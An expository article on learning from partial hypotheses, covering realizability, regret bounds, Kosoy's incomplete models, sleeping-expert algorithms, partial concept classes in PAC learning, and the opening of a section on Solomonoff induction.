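# Learning from hypotheses that predict only part of what is observed

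## Learning when no hypothesis describes the whole world

A partial hypothesis predicts only some of what a learner will observe. A tide table, for example, predicts the height of the water in a harbour hour by hour but not which boats will come in. Most of the mathematical theory of learning deals with complete hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible course of observations. That theory gives strong guarantees if one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right, but this is almost never true for a learner smaller than the world it observes. The study of partial hypotheses is about what such a learner can still predict reliably, and how well it can act on predictions that have gaps.

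Statisticians, economists and philosophers have long represented incomplete knowledge by sets of probability distributions, an approach called imprecise probability. Separately, computer scientists built forecasters that pool the advice of many experts, some of whom abstain. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI, combined the two in a 2017 paper on forecasting. She and Alex Appel later extended the approach to decisions under the name infra-Bayesianism.

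### The guarantee when the truth is in the class

A learner sees symbols x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on from a finite alphabet and, before each one, gives a probability for every symbol that might come next. A complete hypothesis ν assigns a probability ν(x₁…xₙ) to every finite string. Its forecast for a next symbol is the probability of the string with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the string so far. The learner's hypothesis class is the collection of hypotheses it works with. Learning theorists often score forecasts by log loss, under which a forecaster that gave probability p to the symbol that then appeared loses −ln p nats. The loss is 0.69 nats when p is 1/2, 0.01 when p is 0.99, and infinite when p is zero. Since the probabilities of successive symbols multiply, their losses add, and the total loss on a string is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster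 gave to the whole string.

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis ν a positive prior weight w(ν), with the weights summing to one, and forecasts with the weighted average

ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x₁…xₙ).

This is the same as updating by Bayes' rule. After each symbol, the update multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the ratio of the hypothesis's forecast for that symbol to the mixture's.

Suppose now that some member μ, with prior weight w, is the distribution that really generates the data. Every term in the sum is at least zero, so the sum is at least as large as the single term for μ:

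ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w · μ(x₁…xₙ).

This property is called dominance. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds the total loss of μ by at most ln(1/w). If the true hypothesis has prior weight 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the learner's total loss is at most 20 · ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats higher than if it had known the truth from the start, however many symbols it predicts.

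Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, uses this to bound the forecast errors. The squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all symbols and all time steps, have an expected total of at most ln(1/w). If w = 2⁻²⁰, that total is about 13.9, so the expected number of steps at which the forecast for at least one symbol is off by more than 0.1 is at most 13.9/0.01, or about 1,390, even in an infinite sequence. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives a shorter argument for the case where the true source is deterministic. If p is the probability the learner assigns to the correct symbol, 1 − p never exceeds −ln p, so the probabilities it assigns to wrong symbols add up to at most 13.9 over all time.

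Dominance also guarantees that the learner's probabilities converge to the true ones for all future events at once, however far off. This follows from the theorem on the merging of opinions, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 under a condition that dominance implies. The time it takes to learn depends on the prior weight, but once the learner's probabilities are close to the true ones, it can trust its long-range forecasts as much as its forecast for the next symbol.

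### Why a learner inside its world cannot count on this

Realizability is the assumption that the true distribution is in the class. Hutter regards it as "not a serious constraint" once the class is large enough. His widest class contains every distribution that a program can compute or at least approximate from below, and he argues that all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision.

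Vanessa Kosoy (2017) points out in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that a forecaster using a mixture of models always needs more computation than each model in it, since it has to run them. Realizability therefore requires the environment to be simpler than the observer. Enlarging the class of models does not help, because the forecaster then needs more computation too, and no computer can compute the mixture over Hutter's widest class. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls the underlying limit irreflexivity, meaning that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself.

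*On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem* (Ryabko, 2010) gives a construction that makes this point exact. For any forecaster of bits, it defines an environment that emits, at each step, whichever bit the forecaster gave the lower probability. That probability is at most 1/2, so the forecaster loses at least ln 2 per step, or n · ln 2 after n steps. If the environment were in the forecaster's class with weight 2⁻²⁰, dominance would cap the total loss at 20 · ln 2, but the loss would exceed that cap at the twenty-first bit. The same argument works for any positive weight, so the environment is outside the class, whatever the class is. The environment is deterministic and takes barely more computation than the forecaster, since it only runs the forecaster and picks the smaller of two numbers.

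Few environments are so hostile, but many contain a copy of the learner, other agents who respond to its forecasts, or the hardware it runs on. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described the self-referential case as a kind of infinite loop, in which somebody hears a prediction of what they will do and does the opposite. She also made a more general criticism, that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Every hypothesis they can run has low complexity, so they give this belief probability one, and no evidence can lower it.

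Hutter shows that a similar bound holds when a member of the class is only nearly right. If some member stays within c nats of the true distribution, the learner's excess loss is at most ln(1/w) + c. But c has to cover the whole sequence. A model that falls short by only a thousandth of a nat per symbol is a thousand nats behind after a million symbols, and if it keeps falling short at that rate, the gap eventually exceeds any finite c.

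Vinayak Pathak raised a different objection in a comment under Gelb's post. He granted that a learner cannot simulate a process more complex than itself, but questioned why it would need to. He imagined a learner that must find out which of two functions is labelling graphs. One returns the size of the largest clique (a set of points all joined to one another), and the other returns the size of the largest independent set (a set of points with no joins among them). Both are NP-hard to compute, so no efficient learner can run either hypothesis if, as most computer scientists assume, NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms. Yet a learner that can choose its own examples needs only one, a graph on n points with every pair joined. Its label is n if the function measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets. Pathak concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on the complexity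 of the class as a whole, not on the complexity of its individual members.

Kosoy replied in the comments to Gelb's post that this is true but mostly immaterial, because outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. Realizability requires a class that people can write down without already knowing everything about the universe, that a learner can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. She finds it extremely implausible that any class meets all three requirements. The first requirement is much of the reason. We build learners because we cannot hardcode what we know, let alone what we don't, so the class has to be very broad and mostly uninformative.

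Pathak is right about classes, and standard theory supports him. The number of examples a learner needs is usually measured by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that members of the class can label in every possible way, which depends only on the class. It does not measure computing time, though. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes a class, constructed by Decatur, Goldreich and Ron, that has small VC dimension and can in principle be learned from few examples, but for which any fast learner needs far more if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Pathak's example also concerns only identifying a hypothesis, not forecasting with it. A learner that has discovered that the labels are clique sizes still cannot compute the label of the next large graph, and Pathak allowed that his sense of "learning" might differ from the post's. Kosoy's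 three demands remain a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem. Ryabko's construction proves the narrower result that every forecaster's class leaves out some environment that needs only slightly more computation than the forecaster itself.

### What a learner keeps when every member is false

Bayesian updating does not break down when realizability fails. Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what it does instead, for observations drawn independently from one fixed distribution p*. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, restate his result for a finite class: the posterior concentrates on the members closest to p* in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence of a member p is

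D(p* ‖ p) = Σ p*(x) · ln( p*(x) / p(x) ),

which is the extra log loss per observation that a forecaster should expect from using p in place of p*. The reason for the convergence is the law of large numbers. If one member is closer than another by 0.01 nats, the logarithm of the odds between them drifts by about 0.01 per observation, and after 2,000 observations the odds stand near e²⁰, some 500 million to one.

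The hypothesis closest to the truth may still be badly wrong about what someone cares about. Bervoets and colleagues consider an agent who studies diet, sleep and health and wrongly assumes that diet and sleep are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that half the population eats well, half sleeps well, and nine people in ten do both or neither. The closest distribution in which diet and sleep are independent gets the first two proportions right but puts the chance that a person does both or neither at one half. More data makes the agent more confident in this estimate instead of correcting it.

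They show that a more sluggish learner can do better. At each step it moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior, by a fraction that shrinks as observations accumulate, and its forecast converges to the closest average of members instead of the closest single member. In one of their examples, three symbols each have true probability 1/3, and each of three candidate distributions gives a different symbol 1/5 and the other two 2/5. With equal prior weights, the Bayesian posterior concentrates on the candidate that gives 1/5 to whichever symbol has been rarest so far, so the forecast for that symbol is near 1/5 most of the time. The sluggish learner's forecast converges to 1/3 for every symbol. Sluggish updating in effect widens the class to all averages of its members, but if the true distribution lies outside those too, the forecast still converges only to the nearest average.

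Berk's setting also needs the independent draws, or something that plays the same role. Gelb gives an example without them. Laplace's rule of succession, which is Bayesian updating over all possible biases of a coin, forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(N + 2) after h heads in N tosses. Suppose the tosses come up one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. At the end of every run, the rule gives a probability near 2/3 to the side that won't come up at all in the next run. Its forecasts never converge, and they favor the wrong side for longer in each run.

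One guarantee needs no assumption about the source. The inequality ξ ≥ w(ν) · ν holds on every string for every member ν, whether or not ν is true. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of any member ν, including the one that predicts the actual sequence best, by at most ln(1/w(ν)). The excess over the best member's loss is the learner's regret, and bounding it is the standard aim of forecasting theory when realizability cannot be assumed.

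Such a bound compares totals, and a total can hide the loss of a perfectly good rule. Consider bits that come in pairs, the second always a copy of the first, where the first bit of each pair (the free bit) is 1 nine times in ten. The class has two members:

- Member A knows the copying rule and guesses badly at the free bits, giving 1 a probability of 0.1.
- Member B treats all bits as independent tosses that come up 1 with probability 0.9.

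Per pair, A loses 2.08 nats on average, all of it on the free bit, and B loses 0.65, half on each bit. After a hundred pairs, B is about 143 nats ahead and A's weight is almost zero. From then on, when a free bit is 0, the mixture gives probability 0.9 to the next bit being 1, although it is certain to be 0. The regret bound holds throughout. Even a version of A that gave 0 and 1 equal probability on the free bits would eventually fall behind B, because it would lose 0.69 nats per pair. The copying rule is correct, but a complete hypothesis that includes it must also predict the free bits, and its losses on those predictions count against the rule.

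Kosoy observes that regret bounds also usually cover only short-term forecasts, because the learner has too little data for longer ones. A learner that forecasts the next symbol is tested at every step, but one that forecasts stretches of a thousand symbols gets only one complete test per thousand. Ryabko shows how much the results depend on the way forecasts are measured. His strict measure is total variation, the largest gap between forecast and true probability over all future events. By that measure, predicting as well as the best member of a class on arbitrary data is no harder than predicting well when the truth is in the class, but either is possible only for small classes. Even the class of all biased coins is too large. Each bias has its own set of sequences, those with the matching long-run frequency. These sets do not overlap and there are uncountably many of them, so no single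 forecaster can give them all positive probability.

Ryabko's looser measure is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the next-symbol forecast. It works for much larger classes of processes. For example, one forecaster does at least as well as every process with finite memory, whatever the data. But it measures forecasts only one step ahead, and only on average over time. A forecaster that errs by a fixed amount at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only twenty errors in the first million steps, so its average error goes to zero even if those are the steps that matter.

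### Hypotheses that leave something open

Kosoy starts from the idea that a very complex environment may still have some simple features, and that a forecast should capture them. Her incomplete models, here called partial hypotheses, are convex sets of probability distributions over infinite sequences. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. A partial hypothesis is true if the distribution that generates the data is in the set. The hypothesis doesn't specify which member that is or assign weights to the members.

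Under the copy rule, the observations are bits, and every second bit copies the one before it. The set contains every distribution that gives this pattern probability one. It includes the source in the example above, a source whose free bits are fair coin tosses, and one whose free bits no computer could generate. It also includes an environment that runs the forecaster, emits whichever free bit the forecaster gave the lower probability, and then repeats that bit. Kosoy's definition explicitly allows the environment to choose within the set in response to the forecasts.

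**The odd symbol.** The alphabet is 0, 1, 2, 3, and the hypothesis is that the next symbol is odd. The set contains every distribution with p₁ + p₃ = 1, however the probability is split between 1 and 3. Unlike the copy rule, which makes no prediction at certain times, this hypothesis constrains every symbol but never fully determines one.

In the noisy sensor example, the alphabet is 0, 1, 2, and the hypothesis is that each symbol has probability at least 0.1 at every step. Kosoy interprets this as a sensor that, with probability 0.3, reports a uniformly random symbol in place of the real state. The noise contributes 0.1 to each symbol's probability, and the remaining 0.7 can be split among the symbols in any way, so any process observed through such a sensor satisfies the hypothesis.

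Several partial hypotheses can be true of the same source, whereas at most one complete hypothesis can be the true distribution. For example, the source with copied bits and free bits that are 1 nine times in ten satisfies both the copy rule and the hypothesis that every free bit is more likely to be 1 than 0. A learner can therefore aim to make predictions consistent with all its true partial hypotheses at once, and Kosoy's 2017 convergence theorem shows that this is possible for countable classes.

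Philosophers had already used such sets to describe a person's beliefs. They call a closed convex set of this kind (closed means that it includes its boundary) a credal set, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. For a single yes-or-no event, a credal set is an interval [l, u] of probabilities, such as [0.3, 0.45], the example in Kosoy's interview. A precise forecast is an interval of zero width, and the interval [0, 1] makes no prediction. Under the copy rule, the probability of a 1 has the interval [0, 1] for a free bit and [1, 1] for a bit that copies a 1.

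The lower expectation of a quantity under a credal set is the smallest expected value that any member of the set gives it. Suppose the reward equals the noisy sensor's reading, so that symbol 2 gives a reward of 2. The worst member puts probability 0.8 on 0, the most it can, since 1 and 2 must each have at least 0.1. The lower expectation is therefore 0.8 · 0 + 0.1 · 1 + 0.1 · 2 = 0.3. The most favourable member puts 0.8 on 2, which gives an upper expectation of 1.7. An agent that picks the action with the highest lower expectation of reward is using the maximin rule.

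Lower expectations also show how silence differs from a 50/50 forecast. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the next bit is 1, and another pays 1 if it is 0.

| Hypothesis about the next bit | Interval for a 1 | Lower expectation, ticket on 1 | Lower expectation, ticket on 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy rule, after a free bit of 1 | [1, 1] | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin | [0.5, 0.5] | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interval from the interview | [0.3, 0.45] | 0.3 | 0.55 |
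| Silence | [0, 1] | 0 | 0 |

For a precise forecast, the two values add up to 1. For an interval, they add up to 1 minus its width, because a different member of the set is worst for each ticket. With no forecast, each ticket has a guaranteed value of 0, even though the pair always pays 1.

The fair-coin hypothesis is a strong claim that data can refute. It implies that about half of a long run of bits will be 1s, and it gives a run of a thousand 1s a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. No sequence of bits counts against a hypothesis that makes no prediction about them. A learner can't reproduce this lack of prediction by spreading prior weights over the members of the set, an approach that Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Kosoy. The weighted distributions average to a single distribution, which makes definite forecasts about every bit. For instance, equal weights on all the biases of a coin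 give Laplace's rule, which starts at exactly one half and, after ten 1s in a row, puts the chance of another at 11/12.

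## Predictors that abstain

To join a Bayesian mixture, the copy rule needs some forecast for the free bits, and even a fair coin can cost it nearly all its weight. Suppose the true sequence is all zeros, read in pairs, and a learner starts with equal weight on two complete hypotheses:

- H1 is the copy rule with a fair coin for each first bit.
- H2 is certain that each first bit is 0 and gives probability 0.9 to the second bit being a copy of it.

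H1 gives each pair of zeros probability 0.5 · 1 = 0.5, and H2 gives it 1 · 0.9 = 0.9. After 100 pairs, H1 has likelihood 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and H2 has 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. H1's share of the weight is about 3 × 10⁻²⁶, so the mixture still gives each copy a probability of 0.9, even though H1 has predicted every second bit perfectly. A larger prior weight for H1 only delays this. Each pair shifts the odds toward H2 by a factor of 1.8, so even if H1 starts with 999 times the weight of H2, it has less weight than H2 after the twelfth pair.

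No other fixed filling is safe either. Filling the gaps with zeros would work on this sequence, but the first free bit that came up 1 would refute the whole hypothesis, including the copy rule. To choose a good filling, the learner would have to know how the free bits behave, which the copy rule doesn't specify.

### An algorithm for specialists

In *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997), Freund, Schapire and colleagues allow a hypothesis to abstain and judge it only on the rounds when it makes a forecast. They call such a hypothesis a specialist, which is awake when it forecasts and asleep otherwise. Later papers also use the name sleeping experts. One application was sorting news articles by topic, where each word has a specialist that is awake only when the word appears in the article. The vocabulary has about 100,000 words, but only a small fraction of the specialists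 are awake for any one article.

The framework came from Avrim Blum, who had assumed that some specialists never make a mistake and that at least one of these is awake in every round. Freund and colleagues do without that assumption. In their version, an adversary may choose which specialists are awake, what they forecast and what then happens. Their algorithm for log loss, SBayes, starts with a prior weight pᵢ for each specialist i, with the weights summing to one. Each round has three steps:

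1. The learner finds out which specialists are awake and what probability xᵢ(y) each of them gives to every possible next symbol y.
2. It forecasts with their weighted average, q(y) = Σ pᵢ · xᵢ(y) / Σ pᵢ, where both sums run over the awake specialists only.
3. The next symbol y appears. The learner multiplies the weight of each awake specialist by xᵢ(y)/q(y) and leaves the other weights alone.

After the update, the awake specialists' weights add up to Σ pᵢ · xᵢ(y)/q(y). By the definition of q, this equals Σ pᵢ, their total before the update. The update therefore only redistributes weight among the awake specialists. If every specialist is always awake, the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating.

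To see what the algorithm guarantees, take a specialist with prior weight w. Each of its awake rounds multiplies its weight by the ratio of its probability for the symbol that appeared to the learner's probability for that symbol. After any number of rounds, its weight is

w · Π x(y)/q(y), with the product over its awake rounds.

All the weights are at least zero and they add up to one, so this number is at most 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

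learner's log loss − specialist's log loss ≤ ln(1/w),

where both losses are totals over the rounds when the specialist was awake. The allowance is the same as in the dominance bound, but the comparison leaves out every round on which the specialist made no forecast. It holds for all the specialists at once, whatever the data.

In the example, the copy rule can be made a specialist that abstains on first bits, with H2 unchanged. On first bits only H2 predicts, so the learner forecasts 0 with certainty and no weight changes. On second bits both predict, and the odds for the copy rule over H2 grow by a factor of 1/0.9 per pair. After 22 pairs the odds are about 10 to 1, and the learner assigns probability 0.99 to the second bit matching the first. After 100 pairs the odds are about 38,000 to 1. The learner's total loss over those 200 bits is 0.69 nats, compared with 11.2 for the mixture that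 used the coin.

The same change lets the copying rule beat its rival in the earlier example, where the free bits were 1 nine times in ten and the rival treated all bits as independent tosses. The rival loses about 0.33 nats per pair on the second bits, where the copying rule loses nothing, so the copying rule is on average 10 to 1 ahead after about seven pairs.

Freund and colleagues also prove a bound for teams of specialists, because there may be no single specialist that is awake for long. The bound holds for any comparison weights uᵢ that add up to one, and it compares two sums over all rounds. The first sum adds up the learner's loss in each round times the total comparison weight of the specialists awake in that round. The second adds up each awake specialist's loss times its own uᵢ. The first sum exceeds the second by at most Σ uᵢ · ln(uᵢ/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the prior weight. Putting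 all the comparison weight on one specialist gives back the single-specialist bound, ln(1/w). If the prior is uniform over m specialists and exactly one member of a k-member team is awake in each round, the learner's total loss exceeds the team's by at most k · ln(m/k).

A team of specialists can replace a very large class of complete hypotheses. Suppose the learner predicts each bit from the previous five using a lookup table. Five bits form 32 possible contexts, so there are 2³² possible tables, about 4.3 billion. Instead of keeping a weight for every table, Freund and colleagues keep a weight for each of 64 specialists, one for every combination of a context and a predicted bit. A specialist predicts only in its own context, so two predict in each round. The version of their algorithm that counts expected mistakes has exactly the same guarantee as an algorithm with a weight for every table.

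### Abstaining as agreeing with the learner

Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, arrive at the same algorithm from a different problem. There, each expert supplies its own loss function, which the learner uses to score both the expert and itself. An expert is asleep in a round when its loss function is zero whatever happens. An awake expert gains weight if its loss is lower than the learner's and loses weight if its loss is higher, while a sleeping expert's weight stays the same.

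Bayesian updating also leaves a hypothesis's weight unchanged if the hypothesis made the same forecast as the mixture. Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth (2012), in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, use this to describe abstention in purely Bayesian terms, and credit Chernov and Vovk with the idea. They assign the mixture's forecast to each specialist that is abstaining, or "sleeping", and then run the ordinary Bayesian algorithm on all the specialists.

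The definition is circular, because the learner's forecast is an average that includes the sleepers' forecasts. But the circle has one consistent solution. Let P be the total weight of the awake specialists and a(y) their average forecast. The learner's forecast must satisfy

q(y) = P · a(y) + (1 − P) · q(y).

As long as P is above zero, the only solution is q(y) = a(y), the forecast in step 2. In the example, H2 starts with half the weight and assigns probability 1 to the first bit being 0. The equation is then q(0) = 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · q(0), so q(0) = 1. The sleeping copy rule is therefore also assigned a forecast of 1, instead of the 0.5 it would have been given by the coin.

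Each specialist is now a complete hypothesis, so the dominance bound applies to it. On rounds when the specialist abstains, its loss equals the learner's, so these losses cancel and the bound covers only the rounds when it predicts. The same method works in a universal predictor that fills a rule's gaps with its own forecasts.

Koolen and colleagues acknowledge that this may look like a kludge, and compare it to a democracy, where people who abstain in effect endorse the votes of those who take part. Oddly, the completed hypothesis's forecasts for the free bits depend on which other specialists are in the class and how much weight they have, so adding a new specialist changes them. These forecasts serve to keep the copy rule's weight steady, and the copy rule itself still implies nothing about the free bits.

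Chernov and Vovk's method also works for other ways of scoring forecasts. For each expert, the learner keeps a number that starts at 1. After every round when the expert is awake, the learner multiplies the number by exp(η × (its own loss − the expert's loss)), where η is a constant that depends on the loss function. In each round, the learner chooses a forecast that keeps the weighted average of these numbers from rising, whichever outcome occurs. Such a forecast always exists if the loss function is mixable, a condition on its shape that log loss and squared error both meet. The average therefore never exceeds 1, so the number for an expert with prior weight w never exceeds 1/w, and the learner's excess loss on that expert's awake rounds is at most ln(1/w)/η. Since η is 1 for log loss and 2 for squared error, the bound for squared error is half as large. If every expert is asleep, the learner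 may forecast anything, because there is no expert to compare it with.

Koolen and colleagues use specialists to predict a source whose best predictor changes over time, with a few predictors from a large collection taking turns at being best. Running Bayes on every possible schedule of turns is NP-hard. They instead split each schedule into separate specialists, one for each predictor in it, and each specialist sleeps when it is not its predictor's turn. The computation is fast because it does not have to coordinate the handovers between specialists in advance. The drawback is that the bound counts every handover twice, once when one specialist goes to sleep and once when the next wakes.

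*Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) also uses the copying convention, but with infinitely many experts. It numbers them from 0 and gives expert e the prior weight 1/((e+1)(e+2)), so ln(1/w) is only 13.8 for expert 999. Sleepers drop out of the equation for the forecast, as they did above, so the learner never has to compute what they would have predicted. The score is the expected number of wrong guesses, which is not mixable, and the learner's excess over an expert can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

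Specialists are also used for problems outside sequence prediction. One is multi-group learning, in which a single predictor has to do well on each of many possibly overlapping groups. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) starts from Tosh and Hsu's 2022 reduction of this problem to sleeping experts. Sleeping experts suit the problem because an expert on one group can sleep whenever an input comes from outside that group. With n examples, the excess error of Tosh and Hsu's method falls at a rate of 1/√n.

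### What a specialist cannot express

Kosoy notes that, for forecasts of the next symbol alone, specialists cover the copy rule, and that if the alphabet is finite, they also cover any other hypothesis that fixes the next symbol's distribution at certain times and leaves it open at others. A specialist must either give a probability to every symbol or make no forecast, so specialists do not cover the odd-symbol hypothesis, which leaves the split between 1 and 3 open.

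Dividing it equally brings back the problem with the coin. Suppose every symbol is 3, and a rival hypothesis assigns probability 0.6 to 3 and 0.2 each to 0 and 2. The odds for the rival grow by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 with each symbol and reach about 80 million to one after 100 symbols. The learner then keeps giving even numbers a probability of almost 0.4, although the rule that excludes them has never failed.

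Recoding the symbols helps with this rule. If the learner predicts first whether the symbol is odd and then whether it is above 1, a specialist can predict on the first question and abstain on the second. But with that order of questions, no specialist can represent the hypothesis that the symbol is above 1 with probability 0.7. The learner already knows whether the symbol is odd when it reaches the second question, and the hypothesis doesn't determine how the probability of being above 1 depends on that. The noisy sensor is even further from being a specialist, because it guarantees only that each symbol has probability at least 0.1, which doesn't determine a prediction for any such question.

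The guarantee also covers only forecasts one step ahead. For complete hypotheses, the merging of opinions extended it to all future events, but that result requires the mixture to dominate the true source. The completed copy rule generates its free bits from the learner's own forecasts, and there is no reason to expect the true source to generate them that way. The allowance of ln(1/w) is also a total that doesn't shrink for a specialist that seldom wakes. If a rule with prior weight 2⁻²⁰ is awake for only five rounds, the learner may lose 13.9 nats more than the rule over those rounds, so it could ignore the rule in all five.

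### Functions that are undefined on some inputs

Hypotheses with gaps also appear in the theory of classification, where a learner sees labelled examples and has to label new inputs. A concept in this theory is a function that labels every input 0 or 1. In *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) study partial concepts, which may also take the value ⋆, for undefined. They ask when a class of partial concepts is PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable. A class is PAC learnable if, for any ε and δ above zero, some finite number of independent examples is enough for the learner to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs.

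The main example is linear classification with a margin. The inputs are points in a ball of radius R, a flat boundary separates the 1s from the 0s, and no point lies within distance γ of the boundary. A partial concept represents this by being undefined (⋆) in the strip around the boundary. The VC dimension of a partial class counts only labellings that do not use ⋆. For margin classifiers it is of the order of R²/γ², however many dimensions the space has. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, it is of the order of 100, even in a space of a million dimensions. The class of all linear classifiers in that space has a VC dimension of about a million.

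An undefined value in a partial concept rules out an input, whereas abstaining only withholds a prediction about it. Alon and colleagues assume that all examples come from the region where the true concept is defined. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), reviewing the version where examples arrive one at a time, states that an input on which the true hypothesis is undefined cannot appear with any label. A point in the strip therefore refutes a margin concept, but no value of a free bit can refute the copy rule. A partial concept makes a stronger claim than a total concept that agrees with it wherever it is defined, because it also restricts which inputs occur, while the copy rule makes a weaker claim than any of its completions.

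Alon and colleagues prove that a partial class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, as for classes of total concepts. But empirical risk minimisation, the standard method for total classes, no longer works. It picks a member of the class that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. It fails, for example, on the class of all concepts that assign 0 to half of n inputs and are undefined (⋆) on the other half. No concept outputs 1, so the VC dimension is zero, and a learner that always answers 0 is never wrong. A learner that has to output a member of the class must guess which half the inputs come from, since an answer of ⋆ counts as an error. If it has seen fewer than n/4 examples, it must guess at least n/4 further inputs, and it will very probably get a constant fraction of them wrong.

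In this case, filling every gap with 0 solves the problem, because it leaves a single total function. Alon and colleagues show that for some partial classes no filling works. They define a disambiguation, or completion, of a partial class as a class of total concepts that can fit every finite sample the partial class can fit. They prove that some partial class has VC dimension 1, and so is easy to learn, but that all its completions have infinite VC dimension and so are unlearnable. They also prove that there is a partial class of VC dimension 1 such that, for any total class, some algorithm that minimises errors over that total class fails to learn the partial class.

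The successful learner in their proof labels each new input by going back to the whole training set, as a nearest-neighbour method does, without ever writing down a hypothesis. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) gives another method, which needs only yes-or-no answers about whether any concept in the class fits a given set of labelled examples. When the labels are consistent with the class, the learner needs polynomially many such answers, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly as the cube of the VC dimension.

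It is unclear how far the impossibility result reaches in practice. Alon and colleagues derive it from work in communication complexity and graph theory, and they say their proof gives little insight into what the resulting class looks like. They suspected that margin classifiers might be a natural example, but left open whether those have a completion with a VC dimension bounded in terms of R and γ. On a finite set of n inputs, a partial class of VC dimension d always has a completion with at most n^(O(d log n)) members. The limit for total classes of VC dimension d is much smaller, on the order of nᵈ. For d = 1 and n = 1,024, the limit for total classes is 1,025, while n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰. The larger bound is still small enough to be useful, and *The price of multi-group transductive learning* (2026) relies on it in a proof about learning for several groups at once.

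Alon and colleagues had also asked whether learnable completions exist for classes that meet a stricter standard, online learnability. In online learning, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner must keep its total number of mistakes below a fixed limit on every sequence that some concept in the class fits. Cheung, Hatami and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes*, proved that such completions do not always exist by constructing a class that a learner can predict with at most two mistakes, but whose completions all have infinite VC dimension. In the finite version, with n inputs, the VC dimension of every completion grows at least in proportion to log log n. This lower bound grows very slowly, since log₂ log₂ n is about 5 for a billion inputs.

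One way to construct a completion is to fill each undefined value with a learning algorithm's prediction, much as a sleeping specialist adopts the learner's forecast. Cheung and colleagues examine this for Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, which minimizes worst-case mistakes. If the algorithm makes at most d mistakes, the completed class has at most on the order of nᵈ members, but its VC dimension can still grow with the logarithm of n. Copying the forecast is harmless for specialists because it only has to keep one hypothesis's weight steady. In classification, the completed functions must together form a learnable class, and the filled-in values can add patterns that make the class much richer.

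Work from late 2026 considers completions that are only approximately correct. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) discusses ε-disambiguations, in which every partial concept has a total counterpart that contradicts its defined values on at most a fraction ε of the inputs. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) builds approximate completions with a loss function that is zero when the label is ⋆, whereas Alon and colleagues count every ⋆ as an error. The zero loss is closer to how specialists are scored, since undefined points stay in the sample but add nothing to the loss.

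A common way to prove sharp bounds on the number of examples needed is to approximate each function by a series of increasingly fine ones, each close to the one before. Two approximate completions of the same partial concept, one with ε = 1/4 and the other with ε = 1/8, must nearly agree where the concept is defined, but they can differ on every input where it is not. The distance between them therefore need not shrink with ε, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* concludes that such completions cannot be used directly as the successive approximations.

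## Universal induction and rules that fix only some bits

To use specialists, someone has to write down the copy rule and add it to the pool. The universal predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s doesn't need such a list, because it mixes all hypotheses that a program can express, weighted by description length. But each of these hypotheses assigns probabilities to every bit, so none abstains. Until 2011, no one had shown whether such a predictor learns a rule that fixes only some of the bits. The first estimates of how fast it learns date from October 2026.

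### Solomonoff's predictor

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains why the natural class for a universal predictor, all computable probability distributions, doesn't work. The explanation starts from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Like Ryabko's construction, Putnam's argument shows how to construct, from any computable predictor, a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. The mixture over all computable distributions learns every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. No program can even list the computable distributions without including others, because it would have to determine which programs keep producing output forever.

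Solomonoff's approach, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, is to include the programs that get stuck. Imagine a machine that reads coin flips, writes bits one after another and never erases any. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine of this kind, one that can imitate all the others, writes an output that begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The sum is over the programs p that make the machine write x, where each program ends at the last coin flip needed to write x. The length of p in bits is ℓ(p). A 20-bit program adds 2⁻²⁰ to the sum, and a 30-bit program adds about a thousandth of that.

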